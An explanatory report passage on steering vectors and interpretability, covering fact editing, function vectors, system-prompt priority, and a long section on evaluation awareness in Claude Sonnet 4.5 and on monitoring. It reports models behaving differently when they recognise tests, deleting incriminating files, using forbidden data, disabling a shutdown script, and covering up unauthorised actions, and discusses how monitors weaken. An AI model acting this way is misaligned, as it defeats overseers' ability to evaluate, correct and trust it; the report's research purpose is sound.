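Each range covers the five subjects. Research topics were the hardest to edit, or tied for hardest, in every model. Random directions of the same size almost never worked. But beating the original category is a modest standard, and in Llama 3.1 8B the new category became the model's top answer in only 31 per cent of cases. A map trained on one subject could often read categories in another, but usually couldn't edit them.

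A good edit should also change the broader categories when the new fact requires it. If Tokyo moves to France, it should also move to Western Europe and Europe, but if it moves to China, it should stay in Eastern Asia. For places in Llama 3.1 8B, broader categories that should have stayed the same did so 85 per cent of the time. When the country, region and continent should all have changed, the country changed in 30 per cent of cases, the region in 56 per cent and the continent in 63 per cent. If these figures cover the same places, about a third of them moved to the new continent without moving to the new country. The edit seems to shift a place's general location more reliably than it changes one fact and the others that follow from it.

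### Links between things

#### A matrix and a shift

A link such as country to capital, or musician to instrument, takes each subject to its own answer. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) approximated this with a matrix W and a shift b:

o ≈ Ws + b.

Here s is the activation at the subject's last token, and o is the late activation from which the model predicts the answer. The researchers found W and b by measuring how small changes to s affected o in eight examples and averaging the results. They multiplied W by a constant because the measured changes were too small.

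The matrix can discard information, which a shift can't. Suppose the first number in an activation represents a musician's instrument and the second represents their birthplace. Two trumpeters might have activations of (1, 4) and (1, −3). A matrix that keeps only the first number maps both to (1, 0), while a shift leaves them 7 apart. A shift alone also did worse in the researchers' experiments.

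They tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For 48 per cent of the relations, the map gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. It failed badly on others. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6 per cent of the time. The relations that failed most often had people or companies as answers, perhaps because there are so many possible names.

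Running the map backwards gives an edit. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, the researchers changed his activation by

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o),

where o leads to "trumpet" and o′ to "guitar". This worked about as well as replacing the whole activation with that of a guitarist, Cat Stevens. It changes one fact about one person, so every other musician keeps their instrument.

The maps can also reveal information that a model represents but doesn't output. When a prompt stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo, GPT-J completed a third statement with "Oslo". On thousands of prompts like this, the model's top answer was correct 2 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the map's.

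Later work supports the detection result. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained a probe for each relation, such as birthplace or occupation, and tested it on new subjects. The score was the reciprocal of the right answer's rank, so first place counted as 1 and second as 0.5. Scores averaged 0.69 for people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. Sakata and colleagues show that maps of this kind can also edit some relations in newer models, with varying success.

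#### Vectors that trigger a task

Function vectors, described earlier as a substitute for worked examples in a prompt, make the model apply a relation, such as giving antonyms, to whatever the prompt contains, rather than changing a fact about one subject.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, recorded each attention head's average output on prompts that show a task through examples. They then shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed the task. To find the heads that carry the task, they ran the model on the shuffled prompts, replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the original prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They built the function vector from the 10 most effective heads in GPT-J and the 100 most effective in Llama 2 70B.

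The researchers added the vector at the last token of a prompt with no examples, about a third of the way through the model. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, counting only questions that the model could answer after seeing ten examples.

| Model | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% |

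In GPT-J, adding the average activation instead of the selected heads' outputs gave only 9.5 per cent. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When given a prompt such as "When I think of the word [word], it usually means", GPT-J produced the word's antonym 0.3 per cent of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7 per cent of the time with it.

No fixed shift can turn every word into its opposite, so a function vector for antonyms cannot be doing the task itself. It stops working when added in late layers, which suggests that it triggers a computation in the layers after the one where it is added. A developer can therefore use a function vector to select a relation the model can already compute, but probably not to teach it a new one.

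Function vectors are less dependable in other models. Da Silva and colleagues, as described earlier, found that the best settings varied widely. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports unsuccessful attempts to make Gemma 3 models do tasks without examples by adding function vectors.

### Attributes that belong to one person

In a story about an angry Anna and a calm Ben, a high "angry" reading shows that anger is relevant, but not who is angry. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion vectors represent whichever emotion matters at the current token, rather than consistently tracking one person's emotions. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" reading was high both when the model read the executive's desperate emails and when it reasoned about its own situation.

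The researchers suggest that a model can still keep track of each person's emotions by attending back to the tokens where those emotions appeared. A developer can similarly track them by checking where the reading is high. This works if Anna and Ben have separate paragraphs, but less well if Ben describes Anna's anger, because Anna's emotion then appears in Ben's words.

The experiment on preferences provides some evidence that steering can attach an attribute to one item. The researchers added the emotion vector only at the tokens for some activities, and those activities rose or fell in the model's preferences relative to the others. But the activities were separate phrases in a list. A harder test would add the anger vector at Anna's name alone, then ask how Anna and Ben each feel. Steering would pass only if it changed the answer about Anna but not the one about Ben.

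### Which instruction takes priority

Developers often use a system prompt to restrict what a model does, and users sometimes ask for the opposite. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, studied 41 such conflicts, for example between answering in JSON and in plain English. They tested each conflict twice, swapping the two instructions between the system prompt and the user's message, so that a model couldn't appear to obey the system prompt just because it tended to use one format. Simple programs checked which instruction the answer followed.

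All eight models followed an instruction more than 94 per cent of the time when nothing contradicted it. When the user's message contradicted the system prompt, they followed the system prompt between 10 and 96 per cent of the time. Compared with putting both conflicting instructions in the user's message, moving one to the system prompt made Gemma-4-31B follow it more often, by 45 percentage points, but made Llama-3.1-8B follow it less often, by 29 points. More forceful wording in the system prompt helped gpt-oss-20b but made almost no difference to Llama-3.1-8B, which is therefore a reasonable candidate for steering.

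#### Reading the outcome in advance

A probe at the last token of the prompt predicted, with 97 per cent accuracy, which of the conflicting instructions Llama-3.1-8B would follow. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The outcomes of some conflicts are easy to predict, so the researchers also trained a classifier that was given only the instructions in conflict, their wording, and which one was in the system prompt. It reached 80 per cent accuracy. Probes on Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b were 95 and 93 per cent accurate, also well above this kind of classifier.

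However, a probe trained on one type of conflict was right only 50 per cent of the time on other types in Qwen, and 56 per cent in gpt-oss-20b. This suggests that the probes detect the outcome of particular kinds of conflict more than a general signal that the model will follow the system prompt.

#### Steering towards the system prompt

The researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B on four conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and starting with "Hello" or "Greetings". They trained a probe on each conflict, averaged the probes' four directions and added the average at layer 12.

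| Direction added | Strength | Answers following the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13% |
| One conflict's probe | 5 | 11–26% |
| Average of the four probes | 5 | 40% |
| Average of the four probes | 7 | 53% |

The direction that best separated the two outcomes reached only 16 per cent, which is another case of a good detector steering poorly.

Averaging may work because it keeps what the probes share and shrinks what is specific to each. Suppose each probe's direction is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a specific part of length 2, with all these parts at right angles. A single probe then has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with the shared part, and the average of four probes has a similarity of 0.71.

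If the vector controls which instruction takes priority, steering should work whichever instruction is in the system prompt. It did for lists and greetings. For JSON, it worked when the system prompt asked for plain English but not when it asked for JSON. For tense, it also worked with only one of the two instructions in the system prompt. The vector may therefore partly push the model back towards its ordinary way of writing, which would look like obedience whenever the system prompt asks for ordinary writing.

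Some of the answers counted as successes were also poor. When the system prompt required the present tense and the user asked for ways to save money, the steered model replied in the future tense that the user would not be able to find any. The checking program counted this as a success because it checked only for past-tense verbs. In another case, the model started with "Hello" as required, but then wrote that it couldn't engage in conversation and gave a much shorter explanation of photosynthesis than before. The percentages also exclude answers that a filter marked as broken, so a vector that breaks many answers can still score well.

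Steering can therefore change which instruction this model follows, but the evidence covers only four conflicts about format and style. It remains unknown whether steering would help enforce a system prompt that forbids something dangerous.

### Editing a description of an activation

A developer who wants to change a relation could describe the change in words and convert the description into a vector with a natural language autoencoder, the tool Vitenko used to shorten reasoning. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built these autoencoders by training two copies of a model. One copy learned to describe an activation inserted in place of a word in its prompt, and the other learned to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

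The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of text written by Claude. They then used reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that let the second copy rebuild the activation accurately. At the start of this stage, the rebuilt activations explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the originals, and by the end they explained 60 to 80 per cent.

This training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, and the descriptions often contain invented details, such as quotations that aren't in the prompt. Broad themes are more reliable than specifics, and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several tokens. The descriptions don't seem to contain a hidden code, since paraphrasing them or translating them into French barely affected the rebuilt activations.

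The researchers tested steering on Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description at the end of that line suggested the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the description, replacing the rabbit with a mouse, "habit" with "house" and carrots with cheese. As in Vitenko's method, the steering vector was the difference between the activations rebuilt from the original and edited descriptions, and they added it only at that token. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time, though some of the new lines were odd.

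Another experiment is closer to editing a relation. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and when the user asked for an odd number, the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed the description to say that even numbers would earn a penalty, and added the resulting vector at a single token of the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than with a random vector, and all of its answers were still numbers.

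This shows that editing a description can change behaviour without naming the desired answer. But it doesn't show that the vector reversed the relation between even numbers and reward. Without the system prompt, the model always gave an odd number, as the user asked, so a vector that only weakened the reward information would have the same effect. A better test would have the user ask for any number. If the edit had only erased the reward, the model should pick numbers as it normally does, but if it had turned the reward into a penalty, the model should avoid even numbers.

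## Deciding whether partial understanding is enough

Researchers who favour acting on partial understanding often cite the tests that Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model behaved almost perfectly, and steering let Anthropic check whether it did so because it recognised that it was being tested.

### A model that recognised its tests

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports how the model behaved in 100 invented situations designed to tempt models into misbehaving. In one, the model has been sharing its employer's techniques with students. Emails reveal that an upcoming compliance scan could expose this, and that the model could delete the files during system maintenance without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the situations, while the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 per cent. But more than 80 per cent of the time, Sonnet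 4.5 also remarked that it might be in a test.

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic looked for signs of this in the activations. It used a sparse autoencoder to compare the finished model with a version from early in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Features labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "machine-generated text" were among those whose activity had risen most on the test prompts. Feature activity changed very little on ordinary documents.

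Anthropic also exaggerated the differences between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4. If the two models give a possible next token the scores s₁ and s₀, the exaggerated score is

s₁ + α(s₁ − s₀).

With α = 1, a token that scores 3 in the new model and 2 in the old one gets a score of 4. The exaggerated model mentioned tests more often and earlier than Sonnet 4.5 did, including in at least one situation where Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned them. This suggests that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes came close to mentioning a test.

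#### Subtracting the recognition

The researchers then steered Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests, using 14 vectors one at a time. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, and four came from single pairs of prompts. For one of these four, they subtracted the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario." from the one at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario." They steered at every token, chose the strengths by trial and error, and left out garbled answers.

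| Test | Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved | With steering | Sonnet 4 misbehaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented temptations | 0% | 0–9%, depending on the vector | about 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 0% | 0% | – |

In the 100 situations that tempted the model to misbehave, every vector made it mention tests less often. Most vectors caused misbehaviour in at most 5 per cent of the situations, and some caused none. As a control, the researchers steered with ten random features of the same length as the chosen ones. These reduced mentions of tests less and caused no misbehaviour, so the strength of the steering alone doesn't explain the result.

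However, the controls may not cover the most effective vector. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that this vector came from a single prompt pair. The vectors from prompt pairs varied in length, and the researchers did not match their lengths to those of the random features.

The often-quoted rate of about 8 per cent is also imprecise. Eight cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 4 to 15 per cent. The result was the highest among 14 vectors, and selecting the highest result tends to overstate the true rate.

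#### What the result leaves uncertain

A vector for recognising tests might also contain part of a direction for ethical behaviour. Subtracting it would then directly make the model less ethical, whether or not it thought it was being tested. Anthropic considers this less likely because neither the prompt pairs nor the texts that activate the features are about good or bad conduct, but it can't rule it out. Confounds in earlier experiments were often just as hard to see in the prompts.

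Steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. With one of the vectors subtracted, the model deleted the incriminating files without writing anything about whether it should. An unsteered model that misbehaves in these tests usually does write about that. Damage can't explain every case, though. In a longer test, the steered model trained another model on user data marked "DO NOT USE", and wrote that doing so violated the company's policy.

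It is also unclear how much these features matter when nobody is steering the model. The researchers collected 1,000 answers from the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved more often. Among answers that did not mention a test, feature activity predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance.

Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explains only part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over previous models. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to the same steering and sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4, so later training seems to have improved the model in other ways. Anthropic found no evidence that Sonnet 4.5 was trying to fool its evaluators, and suspects that recognising a test simply reminds the model of its principles. Under steering, it mostly followed harmful instructions rather than pursuing goals of its own.

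In retelling the case, Nanda and colleagues write that the model deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass, and that the tests measured its awareness of being tested instead of its alignment. Anthropic's data support the weaker claim that the original tests made the model look somewhat safer than it was.

#### Later audits

Anthropic continued to look for unspoken recognition of tests in 2026. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to describe the model's activations in words. They found cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so, and they checked these findings with other methods. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that this model is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its text is a less complete record of what it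 has recognised.

Outside Anthropic, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. They tested whether the models would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell a test from real use.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar steering on a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Increasing the model's recognition of tests lowered its self-preservation score from 56.7 to 39.9 per cent, an improvement consistent with Anthropic's result. Suppressing recognition left the score almost unchanged, but this is hard to interpret because the unsteered model mentioned tests in only 0.8 per cent of answers, so there may have been little recognition to suppress.

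### The case for practical work

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that the team had given up trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. It would instead work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. They consider the Sonnet 4.5 case a good example of this approach because the researchers got a useful result with one simple vector and a very incomplete understanding of the model.

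One method starts with a distant goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently in tests. Researchers then choose a proxy task, a measurable problem in a current model that should show whether they are getting closer to the goal. Examples include finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model, and predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour.

The team came to this view partly through its own work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, it judged them by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a small number of features. These scores improved, but nobody could say what the improvements made possible. The team had expected probes built on features to work better on unfamiliar text, and only testing showed that they mostly didn't. It still finds sparse autoencoders useful for finding things nobody thought to look for.

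The team also recommends trying simple methods first. In one of its experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved mathematics problems on a computer where it could disable a script that would shut it down, and it sometimes did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it seemed confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations. Another group later found that some OpenAI coding models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

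Nanda and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that full understanding is close. Sparse autoencoders still leave out a substantial part of each activation. When researchers disable one component, others may compensate, which hides what the first one did. Models also now work through long sequences of reasoning and tool use, which are harder to trace than a single next token. The team thinks a few clear structures explain the main features of a model's behaviour, while a long tail of messy rules of thumb accounts for the rest. Steering a broad trait relies on the clear structures, and the messy rules may cause its failures on individual questions.

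### Objections and replies

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to the pragmatic approach because better scores can take the place of better understanding. Interpretability methods take a lot of resources, but under this approach they have to compete on the same tasks with methods that take few, such as prompting. Work then survives if it scores well, whether or not it explains anything. The essay argues that researchers should commit either to understanding models or to improving scores.

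This objection is partly right. On AxBench, for example, a vector that taught researchers a lot about a model would still score lower than a prompt. Nanda and colleagues reply that a proxy task can measure understanding. If one direction controls refusal, removing it should make a model answer harmful requests, and researchers can test that prediction. This is a good reply for explanations that soon produce testable predictions, but a weaker one for work that may need years to produce any.

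A proxy task can also stop measuring what it was meant to measure. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss all strategic deception. They recommend looking continually for ways the task could diverge from the goal, and replacing the task when it does. This depends on researchers noticing the problem, which is hardest for behaviours such as deception, where they often lack reliable labels. Even the hidden-goal task doesn't fully match real conditions. In one version, researchers could search a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, which they wouldn't necessarily have with a real model.

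Another objection is that the most important research is hard to plan. A commenter on the post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. They think some researchers should do it, but that too many already do because they enjoy it. They advise checking after about two weeks whether an exploration has led to anything testable.

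The Sonnet 4.5 case is better evidence for testing findings on real problems than for choosing projects by starting with a task, as Nanda and colleagues do. They report that Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the work, usually follows its curiosity until it understands a behaviour. Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not particularly helpful along the way.

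Full understanding may also be closer than the DeepMind team thinks. In an early image model, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture raised that share to at least 99 per cent, without more training data or a larger model. Cammarata also claims that researchers can understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in this work during talks about buying or working with Cammarata's company, Goodfire.

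testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether these methods work on models whose architectures are secret. Even if they do, knowing what each neuron responds to isn't the same as knowing how millions of them together lead a model to delete a file. Cammarata's results are a good reason to keep funding the ambitious approach, but they don't yet give a developer a replacement for testing.

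### Anthropic's change of priorities

On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had also moved away from trying to explain models completely. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and the team now intends most of its work to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that monitoring a model's text is becoming less dependable. Lindsey cites Mythos 5.2's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A day before Lindsey's announcement, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that monitoring had weakened similarly in the institute's own tests of new models. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, monitors will need to read activations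 as well as text.

The team also spends more time investigating incidents. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. After an incident, investigators want to know what the model was responding to when it acted, and its activations may contain evidence that isn't in its text.

The team has dropped full explanation as its main aim, but its plan still includes some basic science alongside short-term tasks. The team is studying how models think and how the effects of training carry over to new situations.

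Lindsey is optimistic about tools that translate activations into text, and Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on them. But the team says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This seems right, given how often natural language autoencoders invent details.

An unreliable monitor can still be useful as a second check. Suppose a monitor that reads text misses 10 per cent of bad actions and one that reads activations misses 30 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, 0.1 × 0.3 = 3 per cent of bad actions will get past both. But 10 per cent will still get through if the second monitor misses everything the first one does, so a developer should measure the overlap before relying on the second monitor.

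### The evidence each use requires

Exploring a model requires the least evidence, since a mistake mostly wastes research time, but researchers can still fool themselves. In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that probes, sparse autoencoders and even experiments that change activations can similarly give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Anyone who finds a caution direction with a probe should therefore repeat the analysis on a randomly initialised copy of the model. If the probe does as well there, it is probably responding to the words in the text and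 not to anything the model has learned about caution.

An audit needs stronger evidence, and how much depends on what the auditor finds. Misbehaviour under steering is worth investigating even if nobody knows exactly how the vector works. But steering puts a model into unusual states, so the auditor has to steer with random vectors of the same length to rule out damage as the cause, then look for the behaviour by other means, such as more realistic tests. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, the main confound is that the vector may have suppressed ethical behaviour directly. To check, the auditor could find a direction for ethical behaviour from separate examples, remove it from the vector and steer again. If the misbehaviour disappeared, direct suppression was probably the cause.

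A clean audit is harder to interpret than one that finds a problem. When steering causes no misbehaviour, as on the financial crimes test, the model may be safe, or the vector may have failed to suppress the model's recognition of the test. Before relying on a clean result, auditors should show that their method can find a known problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a deliberately misaligned model. AI agents with natural language autoencoders investigated it more successfully than agents without them, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had caused the misalignment.

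A developer can adjust a product's style without being able to explain how the model works. If a verbosity vector makes answers too short, users will notice and the developer can turn it off. The test plan described earlier, including the comparison with a good prompt, is therefore enough if the developer also tests refusals. Refusals need their own test because users may not report that a model has become too willing to help with something dangerous.

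Guaranteeing safe conduct is far more demanding. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each situation, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For this to be below 5 per cent, n must be at least about

3 / p.

Sonnet 4.5's 100 clean results therefore rule out, at that level of confidence, only a rate above about 3 per cent in situations like those tested. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean results. The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which Anthropic's experiment gives reason to doubt. Steering the model away from recognising tests can reduce that problem, but nobody can yet confirm that it stops all recognition.

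UK AISI says that developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. A full account of a model's mechanisms might provide a guarantee with fewer tests, but in a September 2025 interview quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda saw no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough for the robust guarantees some people want. Where even one failure would be unacceptable, a developer should therefore restrict what the model can do, for example by requiring a person's approval before it deletes records.
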